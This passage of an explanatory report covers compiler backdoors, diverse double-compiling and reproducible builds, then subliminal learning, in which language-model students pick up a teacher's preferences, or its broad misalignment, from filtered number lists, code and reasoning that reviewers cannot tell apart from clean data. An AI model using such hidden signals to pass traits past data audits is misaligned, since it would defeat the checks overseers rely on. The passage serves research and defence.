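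Again the files didn't match at first. GCC stored the name of the directory where Wheeler had built it, so he had to use the same name in the test. GCC's build process also copied a support library from one stage to the next when, according to the documentation, it should have recompiled it. The finished compiler therefore contained code from two compilers. After Wheeler corrected the process, all seven files he compared matched, including the main C compiler, which was 6,247,750 bytes long. He didn't test the assembler, the linker or the operating system, so the test could have missed a backdoor in any of those.

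These results answer the question about scale, but they are weaker evidence of how DDC would perform in a real investigation. The only backdoor it caught was one Wheeler already knew about, and he built the GCC and tcc binaries himself. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, have since applied DDC to a binary intended for real use. The unexpected mismatches all had innocent causes, but some took a long time to find. An investigator who got a mismatch from a large compiler might need weeks to work out whether it was a sign of tampering.

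### Does DDC only move the trust to another compiler?

DDC uses a second compiler, `cT`, to check the original compiler, not to replace it. Even a trustworthy `cT` is often unsuitable as a replacement because it is too slow, lacks features or generates code for the wrong processor. Wheeler also accepts that switching to `cT` would move the problem, since an attacker would then only need to corrupt `cT`. With DDC, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers.

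To hide the backdoor in `cA`, a corrupted `cT` would also have to alter `stage1` so that `stage2` came out bit-for-bit identical to the corrupted `cA`. Any other backdoor in `cT` would either have no effect on the test or cause a mismatch.

The defender also chooses `cT`, and can do so long after the attack. An attacker who can't predict that choice has to corrupt every likely candidate, and each corrupted compiler must recognise the source code of the others. The defender can repeat the test with several compilers, or write one specially and keep it secret. Such a compiler needs only enough features to compile `sP`, and speed hardly matters, so it can be much simpler than a commercial one and easier to check. Wheeler points out that attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one weak point. Diverse double-compiling reverses this, because the defender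 needs only one clean compiler and a clean machine to run it on.

An old compiler can be a good choice for `cT`, because it is unlikely to have a trigger for source code written after it. The tester needs to make sure that the copy is really that old and that nobody has tampered with it since.

A more technical objection comes from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who studied programs that different people wrote to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two compilers might likewise share a bug, which DDC would miss. Wheeler replies that DDC is meant to detect deliberate attacks, and that two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident.

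This is a good answer for accidents, but two compilers can also be related in ways that are hard to see. If the suspect compiler was ever used to build `cT`, it could have inserted a backdoor there. Wheeler recommends a `cT` that no version of the suspect compiler has ever compiled. In the GCC demonstration, he gave two reasons to think that icc was independent: a different organisation produced it, and Intel was unlikely to risk a copyright lawsuit by including GCC's source code. Neither reason rules out that Intel once compiled icc with GCC. He added that the demonstration didn't depend on icc being trustworthy, since its purpose was to show that DDC worked on a large compiler.

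Wheeler compares a successful test to proof in a court of law, because testers can seldom prove mathematically that `cT` is clean. They can strengthen the evidence by repeating the test with compilers that have less in common. DDC is a big improvement, because the only direct check before it was to read the suspect compiler's machine code.

### What a successful test leaves open

A successful test shows that a binary does what its source code specifies, but the source code may be harmful. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code to the programs it compiled, and that this code reported data about the programs' use. Wheeler gives this as an example of something DDC would not normally detect, since the binary matches the source if the compiler's source contains the instructions for adding such code.

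The tester also needs to know that the parent's source is harmless. If `sP` contains a backdoor that responds to `sA`, `stage1` and the real parent will insert the same payload, and the files will match. The main proof rules this out by assuming that `sP` specifies an accurate compiler for `sA`, but somebody has to read `sP` to check that.

An attacker could exploit a tester who skips this step. In what Wheeler calls a pop-up attack, the attacker adds a self-reproducing backdoor to the source of one release and deletes it from the next. Thompson similarly removed his changes from the source. A reviewer who reads the releases before and after, but not the one in between, sees only clean code. Wheeler's safest remedy is to run DDC on every release before anyone uses it to compile the next.

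The attacker could also corrupt the operating system so that it shows the tester a clean copy of the compiler but runs a different one. The tester can guard against this by reading the disk from another machine or, more thoroughly, by treating the operating system as part of the compiler and rebuilding it from source as well.

DDC can therefore detect backdoors that are absent from the source code, as Thompson's was. Reviewers still have to find backdoors disguised in the source, and entrants in the Underhanded C Contest have shown how innocent malicious code can look. The supplier must also let outsiders rebuild the binary exactly before they can run the test, and Hatcher's experience with Fedora showed that even a large open-source project might not.

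## Reproducible builds and compilers grown from a small readable seed

Many projects now try to spare outsiders the trouble Hatcher had with Fedora by making their builds reproducible. *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk by Levsen (2026) about the Linux distribution Debian, defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. According to Janneke's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, developers of the GNU tools, which include GCC, had much of this working in the early 1990s, but the practice was largely lost.

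### Why the same source gives different binaries

Builds of the same source differ when something else affects the output. *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) describes how the Go developers found these hidden inputs in their compiler and the tools that come with it. The most common is the current time. A zip archive records when each file in it last changed, so two builds a minute apart produce different archives. The Go developers now write a fixed time into a file in the source code, and the packaging program copies that time into every archive.

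Other causes needed other fixes:

- **File paths.** Go programs contain the full paths of their source files, so that a crash report can point to the right place. A compiler built in one person's home directory therefore differs from one built in another's. Release builds now leave out the part of the path that depends on the machine.
- **User accounts.** The archives recorded the ID number of whoever ran the build. The packaging program now clears it.
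- **Order of work.** The compiler does many jobs at once, and they finish in a different order each time. The developers had to find every list that this affected and sort it before the compiler used it.
- **Ties.** Sorting has its own ambiguity, because a sorting routine can put two equal items in either order, and its choice may change from one Go version to the next. The developers made the old compiler build the new version's sorting routine first, so that every stage breaks ties in the same way.
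- **The host's C compiler.** Some of Go's networking code passed through whichever C compiler the machine had. The developers stopped shipping that code ready-made and removed the need for C from the rest.

Since Go 1.21, released in August 2023, the compiled Go toolchain has depended only on its source code. A developer can build the Linux version on a Windows machine and get the same file as on a Linux machine.

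One exception is the macOS version, which Google has to sign with a secret key. Outsiders can't reproduce the signature, so they remove it from both copies and compare the rest. In agwa.name's *verifying go reproducible builds*, an outside programmer who repeated Google's builds admits using Google's code to remove the signatures without knowing whether it might also remove a backdoor, but was satisfied after later studying the file format. Any comparison looser than bit for bit adds a program that somebody has to check in this way.

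### How much of Debian can outsiders rebuild?

The Go developers could rewrite their own tools, but Debian consists of tens of thousands of packages, mostly written by other people. Its build servers therefore save with each package a file listing the exact versions of the tools they used. A rebuilder installs those versions, compiles the source again and compares the result with the package that users download.

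On 9 May 2026, Levsen reported that in forky, the next Debian release, rebuilders had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs and 98.3% of the packages that work on any processor. The figures for trixie, the current release, were 95.6% and 91.7%. Timestamps cause most of the failures, and file paths are the next most common cause.

A separate test changes the build conditions to find hidden inputs. In Reproducible Builds' results for forky on 64-bit PCs, 95.4% of packages passed and 3.3% came out different. Most of the rest failed to build. The project also maintains a file system that deliberately behaves unpredictably, to expose programs that depend on details such as the order of files in a directory.

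Debian has begun to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in May, in *bits from the release team*, that new packages could no longer enter the next release if rebuilders couldn't reproduce them. The rule also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Older packages that aren't reproducible can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

Most software is probably much less reproducible than Debian. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Jens Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Only 15.4% of one automatic tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of another's matched the published files exactly. A looser comparison, which ignored differences the researchers considered harmless, accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source.

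Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. Another study in the same summary covered 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced. Researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those still matched. Most failures happened because other software the app needed was no longer available.

### What rebuilding catches, and what it misses

Independent rebuilding catches tampering that happens between the source code and the download. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, gives the SolarWinds attack as an example. Malware on the software company's build system added a backdoor to its product Orion during compilation. Wheeler argues that reproducible builds counter such attacks, since a rebuild on a clean machine would not match the tampered binary. But Orion's source wasn't public, so SolarWinds would have had to do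 the rebuild itself or show the source to someone who could.

Anyone can rebuild open-source software, and an attacker who controls one build server can't control what everybody else's machine produces. This only helps if several people rebuild the software. Levsen, who runs Debian's main rebuilding service, asked his audience to set up more such services so that they wouldn't have to trust him alone.

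But Spencer's warning about compilers still applies, because every rebuilder may be using the same infected one. Debian's method makes this more likely, since rebuilders install the exact tools on the list. If the listed version of GCC contained a backdoor like Thompson's, their copies of `login` would all match and all contain the backdoor.

Avoiding this takes either a different compiler, as in DDC, or a way to do without an inherited one.

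### Starting from 357 bytes

Debian's *BOOTSTRAP*, a text file about this gap, compares the usual way of getting a compiler to a "recipe for yogurt: add yogurt to milk". Bootstrapping instead starts with a seed, a program so small that a person can check its machine code. Programmers use the seed to build a slightly better tool from source, then use that tool to build the next, until they reach a modern compiler.

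GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, has taken this furthest. Its builds used to start from about 250 MB of ready-made binaries, including GCC and a set of basic Unix commands. The project's *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%* describes these binaries as practically impossible to audit. In 2023, after several rounds of cuts, the developers replaced the compilers and assemblers in that collection with a single 357-byte program.

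That program, hex0, does almost nothing. It reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips the comments and writes the corresponding bytes. One line of its own source looks like this:

```
58 # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments
```

Here `58` is the number of a processor instruction, and the rest of the line is explanation for people, so hex0 outputs only the byte 58. When hex0 processes its own source, it produces a copy of itself. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* counts the seed as source code because the text and the binary contain the same values in the same order. A reader can check one against the other by hand. Thompson's backdoor was about six times the size of the whole seed, so it would be hard to hide there.

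The rest of the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. The seed builds hex0 from its source. A series of small tools follows, each a little more convenient to program than the last, ending with M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
2. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs programs in a language called Scheme, and one of those programs is a C compiler, MesCC.
3. MesCC compiles a modified version of tcc, the small C compiler on which Wheeler first tried DDC.
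4. With tcc, Guix builds GCC 2.95.3, a version from 2001. More steps lead to GCC 4.9.4 and then to the rest of the system, which has more than 22,000 packages.

The detour through old software is necessary because building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8, released in 2013, and building the C library that goes with it has required Python since 2018. These requirements are convenient for developers who already have the tools, but they create circular dependencies for anyone starting from nothing. Janneke gives the newer RISC-V processors as a harder case, because no version of GCC old enough to build without C++ supported them. A programmer had to add that support to an old version.

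A backdoor that exists only in compiler binaries can't be passed down through this procedure, because no step uses a pre-existing compiler. Reviewers still have to read the source code of every step, and reading all of GCC takes much more work than reading hex0.

### Three versions of GCC and one Mes compiler

Before the 357-byte seed, Guix started from a set of binaries that included Mes, so its developers used DDC to check that compiler. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) reports that people working on the Guix, Debian and Nix distributions each compiled Mes with a different major version of GCC. They then used the three compilers they had built to compile Mes again, and the three final binaries were identical. Later work with tcc produced the same binary.

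Wheeler welcomed the test but thought it added only limited confidence. All three distributions had used GCC and shared many other parts, including the Linux kernel and the main C library. If all three copies of GCC had inherited a backdoor from a common ancestor, they could have produced three identical, infected binaries.

That backdoor would have had to recognise Mes, a program much younger than GCC, so an attacker would probably have needed to update the backdoor. The result with tcc makes such a backdoor even less likely, although Wheeler found the details of that test sketchy. The project planned to repeat the exercise with Clang and Microsoft's C compiler, which have much less in common with GCC.

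### Go's route back to C

Go's developers build each new compiler with an earlier Go release. Go 1.21 starts from Go 1.17, and the chain goes back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C. Building the whole chain therefore requires a C compiler. Go provides no way to build one from a small seed, but Guix does, and in principle one could use the resulting compiler to build Go 1.4.

As with Rust, the build has several stages, and the last two should give identical results. Comparing them is a good test for bugs, but an infected compiler could pass it, as Thompson's did.

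Starting the build with a different compiler is a stronger check. Cox writes that any Go compiler able to build the new source leads to the same final binaries, including one that a tester built using Go 1.4. If the tester compiled Go 1.4 with a C compiler the attacker hadn't touched, a match with Google's published binaries would be evidence against a backdoor inherited from earlier Go releases.

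Google also builds every release on a Linux machine and a Windows machine, and doesn't publish it unless the results match. This protects against tampering with either machine, but not against a backdoor in an older Go compiler that both use. Further rebuilds run daily, and a public report, Go (2026), gives the results.

### What is still left to trust

Guix's seed is 357 bytes, but running the first steps also requires a 25 MiB binary of Guile, a program that runs Scheme code, to direct the build. That binary is about 73,000 times the size of the seed, and Guix's developers are still looking for a way to remove it. In *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, a Reproducible Builds mailing-list discussion, one participant calls the need for Guile and a running kernel the "dark secret" of the Guix bootstrap.

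The kernel handles every file that the build reads or writes, so a malicious kernel could change a compiler as it is saved. Compiling a new kernel from source doesn't solve this by itself, because the old kernel handles the files in that build too. Firmware, the software built into a computer's components, starts running before the kernel and could interfere with it.

All of these depend on hardware. Wheeler thinks DDC could work for chips in principle, but no simple command can check whether two chips are identical. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2, using a method that a single employee at a chip factory could carry out. The malicious part can be as small as one logic gate. X-ray imaging may eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its plans without destroying the chip. But companies that license parts of chip designs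 often forbid their customers to see what is inside, so the designers may not have complete plans.

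## A preference for owls passed on through number sequences

Guix's developers found a way to build a compiler without relying on an older one, but a student model has to learn from its teacher's outputs. The usual precaution is to train only on outputs that look harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this precaution can fail. They trained students on lists of numbers from a teacher that favoured owls, and the students began to favour owls too.

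### The owl experiment, step by step

Teacher and student start as copies of the same model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before every request. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) quotes the opening of the owl prompt: "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for cats, which also tells the model to let its love for the animal influence its answers. The prompt does not change the teacher's weights. In other runs, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher instead.

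The researchers then ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the request lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more numbers of at most three digits, separated by commas. The teacher replies with something like 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample size of around 30,000. Nief and colleagues repeated the procedure on openly released models, using 10,000 replies that had passed the filter.

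The student is a fresh copy of the original model. It trains on the requests and replies without the system prompt, so it never receives the word "owl". Afterwards the researchers ask it to name its favourite animal, wording the question 50 different ways.

According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The control is necessary because fine-tuning on thousands of number lists could change a model's answers about animals regardless of which model wrote the lists.

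Results were less consistent with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Zur and colleagues count seven successes among the 18 animals that Cloud and colleagues tried, while Nief and colleagues count only four (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). Where the preference transfers, it can also appear in longer answers. Nief and colleagues found students that replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", and Feng and colleagues found students that gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

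### Code, reasoning and misalignment

Few developers train models on random numbers, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with computer code and step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, which developers do use. The teachers' traits passed to the students through these as well.

Cloud and colleagues also tested whether a more worrying trait, misalignment, could be passed on. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, so that it gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Cloud and colleagues used such a model as the teacher. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its number sequences. From its mathematical reasoning, they kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on either kind of data still gave harmful answers, while control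 students did not.

The flaw can thus carry a payload, but an attacker couldn't aim it very well. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes the misalignment that students acquire this way as diffuse and modest. The student gets generally worse but doesn't adopt a particular goal, whereas Thompson's backdoor accepted one password in one program.

### What a reviewer could find in the numbers

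Cloud and colleagues looked for the traits in the training data and couldn't find them. They read many examples themselves. They also asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without being trained on them, but neither method worked reliably.

This seems to satisfy the third condition for a flaw like Thompson's, absence from what reviewers read. The source code of Thompson's compiler is identical whether or not the binary has a backdoor, but the numbers from a teacher that favours owls must differ from those of a neutral teacher, or a student could not learn anything about owls from them. A reader would see nothing in the numbers to connect with owls, though a reviewer who knew which statistics to compute might still find the signal.

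The experiment more clearly meets the fourth condition, survival of a rebuild from clean inputs. The base model is clean and the numbers have passed inspection, but the trait still comes back. Later experiments on chains of models address whether it would also reach the student's own students.

### When teacher and student have different base models

When a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano generated the dataset, a student based on GPT-4.1 nano picked up the teacher's trait, but one based on Qwen2.5 did not. Transfer between different GPT models usually failed too. It worked only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

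Cloud and colleagues treat these failures as evidence that the signal isn't a hint about owls, since a meaningful hint should work on any capable model. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern when the trait was a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and trained students on the answers. Students with the same base model as the teacher improved from 27.3% accuracy to as much as 59.8%. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, but reached 80.9% when they trained it on letter counting directly.

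In 2025, Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. The version that Nature published in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widened this to base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched". Other researchers have since reported transfer between base models that are neither. The Nature version also recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues cautioned that they had tested only simple traits and didn't know how the data carried them.

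### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the base model. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the core of the argument in a few lines.

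Call the change that turned the starting model into the teacher Δ. Let *J* be a table of how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about *J*Δ. The student still has the starting weights, so *J*Δ is also the gap that it has to close. If training minimises half the squared gap, the student's first step is

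η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where η is the step size and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether this step agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the products. This sum, the inner product, is

Δ · (η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η |*J*Δ|².

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if *J*Δ is zero, doesn't move.

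A model with two weights shows how this works. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at 1. Training on the input (1, 0) raises the teacher's first weight to 1.3, so Δ is (0.3, 0). The student trains only on the input (1, 2). The starting model's output for that input is 3, and the teacher's is 3.3. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.3 × (1, 2), or (0.03, 0.06). The inner product with the teacher's change is 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009, which equals 0.1 × 0.3² as the formula requires. For the input (1, 0), the student's output rises from 1 to 1.03, towards the teacher's 1.3.

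If the student had instead started at (0, 3), its output for (1, 2) would be 6, above the teacher's 3.3, and the same training step would change its weights by (−0.27, −0.54). The student's first weight would fall, although training had raised the teacher's. The gap between the outputs would come mostly from the different starting points rather than from what the teacher had learned.

### What the theorem does not promise

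The theorem is about weights and guarantees much less about behaviour. If the teacher's change was one small gradient step on some task, the student's first step can't make it worse at that task. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by following the outputs instead of the weights. On other inputs, the student's output may move away from the teacher's. For the input (1, −1), the two-weight starting model gives 0 and the teacher gives 0.3, but the student gives −0.03 because its second weight also changed, while the teacher's didn't.

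A real student also takes thousands of steps, and the table *J* changes during training. Zhang and Chen trained small networks and found that students learned more as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, up to a certain distance. Beyond that distance, the approximation behind the theorem no longer held and the students did worse.

The theorem also covers only fine-tuned teachers, whereas the owl experiment, like most of the others, gives the teacher its trait through a system prompt. A prompted teacher has exactly the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero, and the theorem needs some extension to cover it.

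### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a much simpler network, which classifies images of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units each and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning.

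The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled images, using only its ten digit outputs. This also changes its three spare outputs, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains on 60,000 images of random noise, learning only to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It never receives a picture of a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit outputs. It then classifies real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3%, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

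At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction in which the student's weights moved with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. These small contributions still produced the result. When the researchers removed them from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the spare outputs equally well. In this network, then, the theorem's mechanism keeps working long after the first step.

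The set-up is unusually favourable to transfer. Li and colleagues argue that noise activates every part of the network, while ordinary images would activate only some of it, and that having too few spare outputs would limit how much can transfer. Zhang and Chen also tested something closer to normal distillation. Their teacher handled both digits and pictures of clothing, and they had secretly trained it to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the weights the teacher had before this secret training, and it learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs on real digit images. A very small fully connected network confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as its teacher. Convolutional networks, which developers often use for images, picked up almost none of the confusion. A shared starting point therefore does not guarantee transfer, because the outputs the student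 copies may contain too little information about the trait.

### Which numbers carry the trait?

Zur and colleagues offered an early explanation of how this happens in language models. A model has tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary but only a few thousand dimensions in which to represent them, so it can't keep them all fully separate. As a result, raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of some unrelated ones. They call such tokens entangled, and found that "owl" was entangled with the number 087. On this account, the owl prompt makes 087 slightly more common in the teacher's lists. The student learns to produce 087 more often, which also raises its probability of producing "owl".

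"It's Owl in the Numbers" tested this without any training. Telling Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved the number 23 raised the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually frequent in that animal's dataset.

However, entangled numbers can't be the whole explanation. When Zur and colleagues stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from choosing any token with a probability below 5%, the owl preference still appeared in about 28% of answers, down from 60%. Traits also transferred when Simon Schrodi and colleagues trained students on data without the entangled tokens. And if training had just made the word "cat" more likely, a student that favours cats should also answer "cat" when asked for its *least* favourite animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026)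 point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it never does.

Schrodi's group proposed that a different set of tokens carries the signal. A teacher that favours owls and one that favours cats would usually continue a list with the same number, but at a few places they would choose different ones. The group calls the tokens at those places divergence tokens. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappears when a student's training skips these tokens. This is strong evidence about where in the data the signal is, but it doesn't explain how training on these tokens leads to a preference for owls.

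The order of the numbers matters less in some models than in others. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies. They built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so that no number depended on the request or on its neighbours. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, these lists produced between 40% and 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models with a billion weights, they produced 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on models trained to follow instructions, similar scrambling removed nearly all of the effect.

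### A steering vector that the student learns

Blank and colleagues study the model's internal workings instead of the data. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to those activations. For example, a steering vector might make the model more cheerful or make it talk about cats.

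According to Blank and colleagues, the teacher's system prompt works much like a steering vector, and the student learns to imitate that vector. They measured the teacher's vector by running the same number requests with the cat prompt and with a neutral one, then averaging the difference in activations. They measured the student's vector as the average change made by fine-tuning. The two vectors grew steadily more similar during training, while students of a neutral teacher showed almost no such similarity.

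They then intervened on both vectors:

- When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, the numbers lost nearly all of their effect, although the cat prompt was still in place.
- When they dropped the prompt and added only the vector, the numbers did pass on the preference.
- Adding the student's vector to the original model made it favour cats without any training.
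- Cancelling that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the preference.

This account also helps to predict which traits will transfer. In a test of 16 animals on Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's stated favourite, and none of these four preferences reached a student. The account also offers a reason why traits fail to transfer between different base models. A vector for cats makes the model talk about cats, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as a slight change in its choice of digits. The filter removes every mention of cats but leaves the side effects. A student with the same base model can best reproduce them by learning the vector, but in a different base model they are unrelated to cats. Adding a fixed vector is a small change to the network itself, so the account also narrows the gap that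 the theorem leaves for prompted teachers.

Other results support it. Morgulis and Hewitt used a steering vector to give the teacher its trait. The vector partly reappeared in the student, at around the same layers, and they could recover a close copy of it from the numbers alone. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared several ways of predicting how training on one trait affects others. Across twelve set-ups, the effect of adding the teacher's vector correlated with the actual changes at 0.35 to 0.81, and measures based on entangled numbers did much worse. They also found transfer to be imprecise. In about three quarters of cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. For example, a student whose teacher preferred emerald could gain more of a liking for green than for emerald.

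In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) disagree with Blank and colleagues about teachers that get their trait from a prompt. In their experiments on Gemma and Llama models, students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even when they acquired the preference just as strongly. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the shift that the teacher's prompt caused just before it wrote numbers. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a vector directly on the prompted teachers' data, and the choice of vector does not explain that failure as easily.

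They agree with Blank and colleagues that the signal depends on accidental features of the individual model. When they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student, the preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. Noise should have weakened any signal that relied on meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and the number nine.

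More complex traits seem to need more than one vector. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a skill that no model could have picked up from its original training data. Students acquired part of the skill from the teacher's unrelated text, but only when they trained on its probabilities and not just its chosen words. On inputs like those in the teacher's training, a student and a steering vector trained for the task each explained nearly 40% of the variation in the network's outputs. On inputs between the training values, the student explained 29% and the vector 11%. The steering vector is the best-supported explanation for simple preferences, but it doesn't account for everything a student can learn this way.

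### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

Most of these experiments on open models train the student with a low-rank (LoRA) adapter. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of this method. They trained Qwen students with adapters of many ranks and found that the effect was weak at very low and at high ranks, and strongest in between. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8, and those for owls, eagles and wolves peaked at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in any of three models.

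If Nief and colleagues were right, developers could avoid the problem by not using adapters. It would also be unclear how much the original results depend on adapters, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Several groups have since found that traits can transfer without low-rank training. Morgulis and Hewitt observed this under full fine-tuning by using steered teachers, whose data carry a stronger signal, and Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia-160M. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that favoured cats generated cats more often than the original model did, even after full fine-tuning.

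Feng and colleagues trace the earlier results to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, but low-rank adapters need a much higher rate than high-rank ones, so the low-rank adapters had barely begun to learn. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared. The lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly, and the effect declined steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time.

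When the dataset grew to 500,000 sequences, students acquired the preference strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. High-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences acquired a weaker preference for cats than students trained twice on 25,800 different ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights and little data can memorise the lists. On their account, a low rank or a large dataset makes memorising harder and favours the simpler solution of adopting the teacher's preference. Consistent with this, penalties that discourage large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, although one might expect them to protect the student.

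These figures come from the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so they show how much of it can transfer, not how much would in a typical run. They still refute the claim that the effect exists only in low-rank training. Four groups, including Nief's, have also produced transfer using plain gradient descent as the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), usually at a much higher learning rate. This contradicts Blank and colleagues' finding that transfer needed an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

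This criticism does not affect another of Nief and colleagues' findings, that the effect can depend heavily on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it. After training with this prompt on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, rank-32 students named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the prompt and 12.9% without it. The original model's rate was 8.9%. In similar tests with cats and eagles, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. A tester who changes the system prompt could therefore easily miss an inherited preference.

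Dubiński and colleagues expect commercial distillation to use much larger and more varied datasets than these experiments, but they haven't tested whether such datasets strengthen the transfer. Feng and colleagues showed that the same numbers can have almost no effect on one student and a strong effect on another, depending on the training settings. They recommend that audits of synthetic data account for how developers will train on it.

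## Hidden traits that reach students built on a different base model

If an inherited trait depends on accidental features of one base model, developers can easily guard against it by taking training data only from teachers with a different base, much as diverse double-compiling uses an unrelated compiler. The first experiments suggested that this would work, because preferences did not pass from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen. The theorem behind subliminal learning doesn't show whether it always works, because it doesn't cover students that start from different weights than the teacher.

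### Changing one thing at a time

Two base models can differ in their initialisation (the random numbers that fill a network before pre-training), their training text and the order of that text. Tang and colleagues separated these factors by using families of small models that vary in only some of them. Most were versions of Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights. Some versions share an initialisation but were trained on the text in a different order, and others differ in both. To vary the text itself, the researchers used OLMo models with a billion weights, trained on three different collections. They also paired Pythia-160M with a Pythia model more than twice its size, and with OLMo, which has a different architecture.

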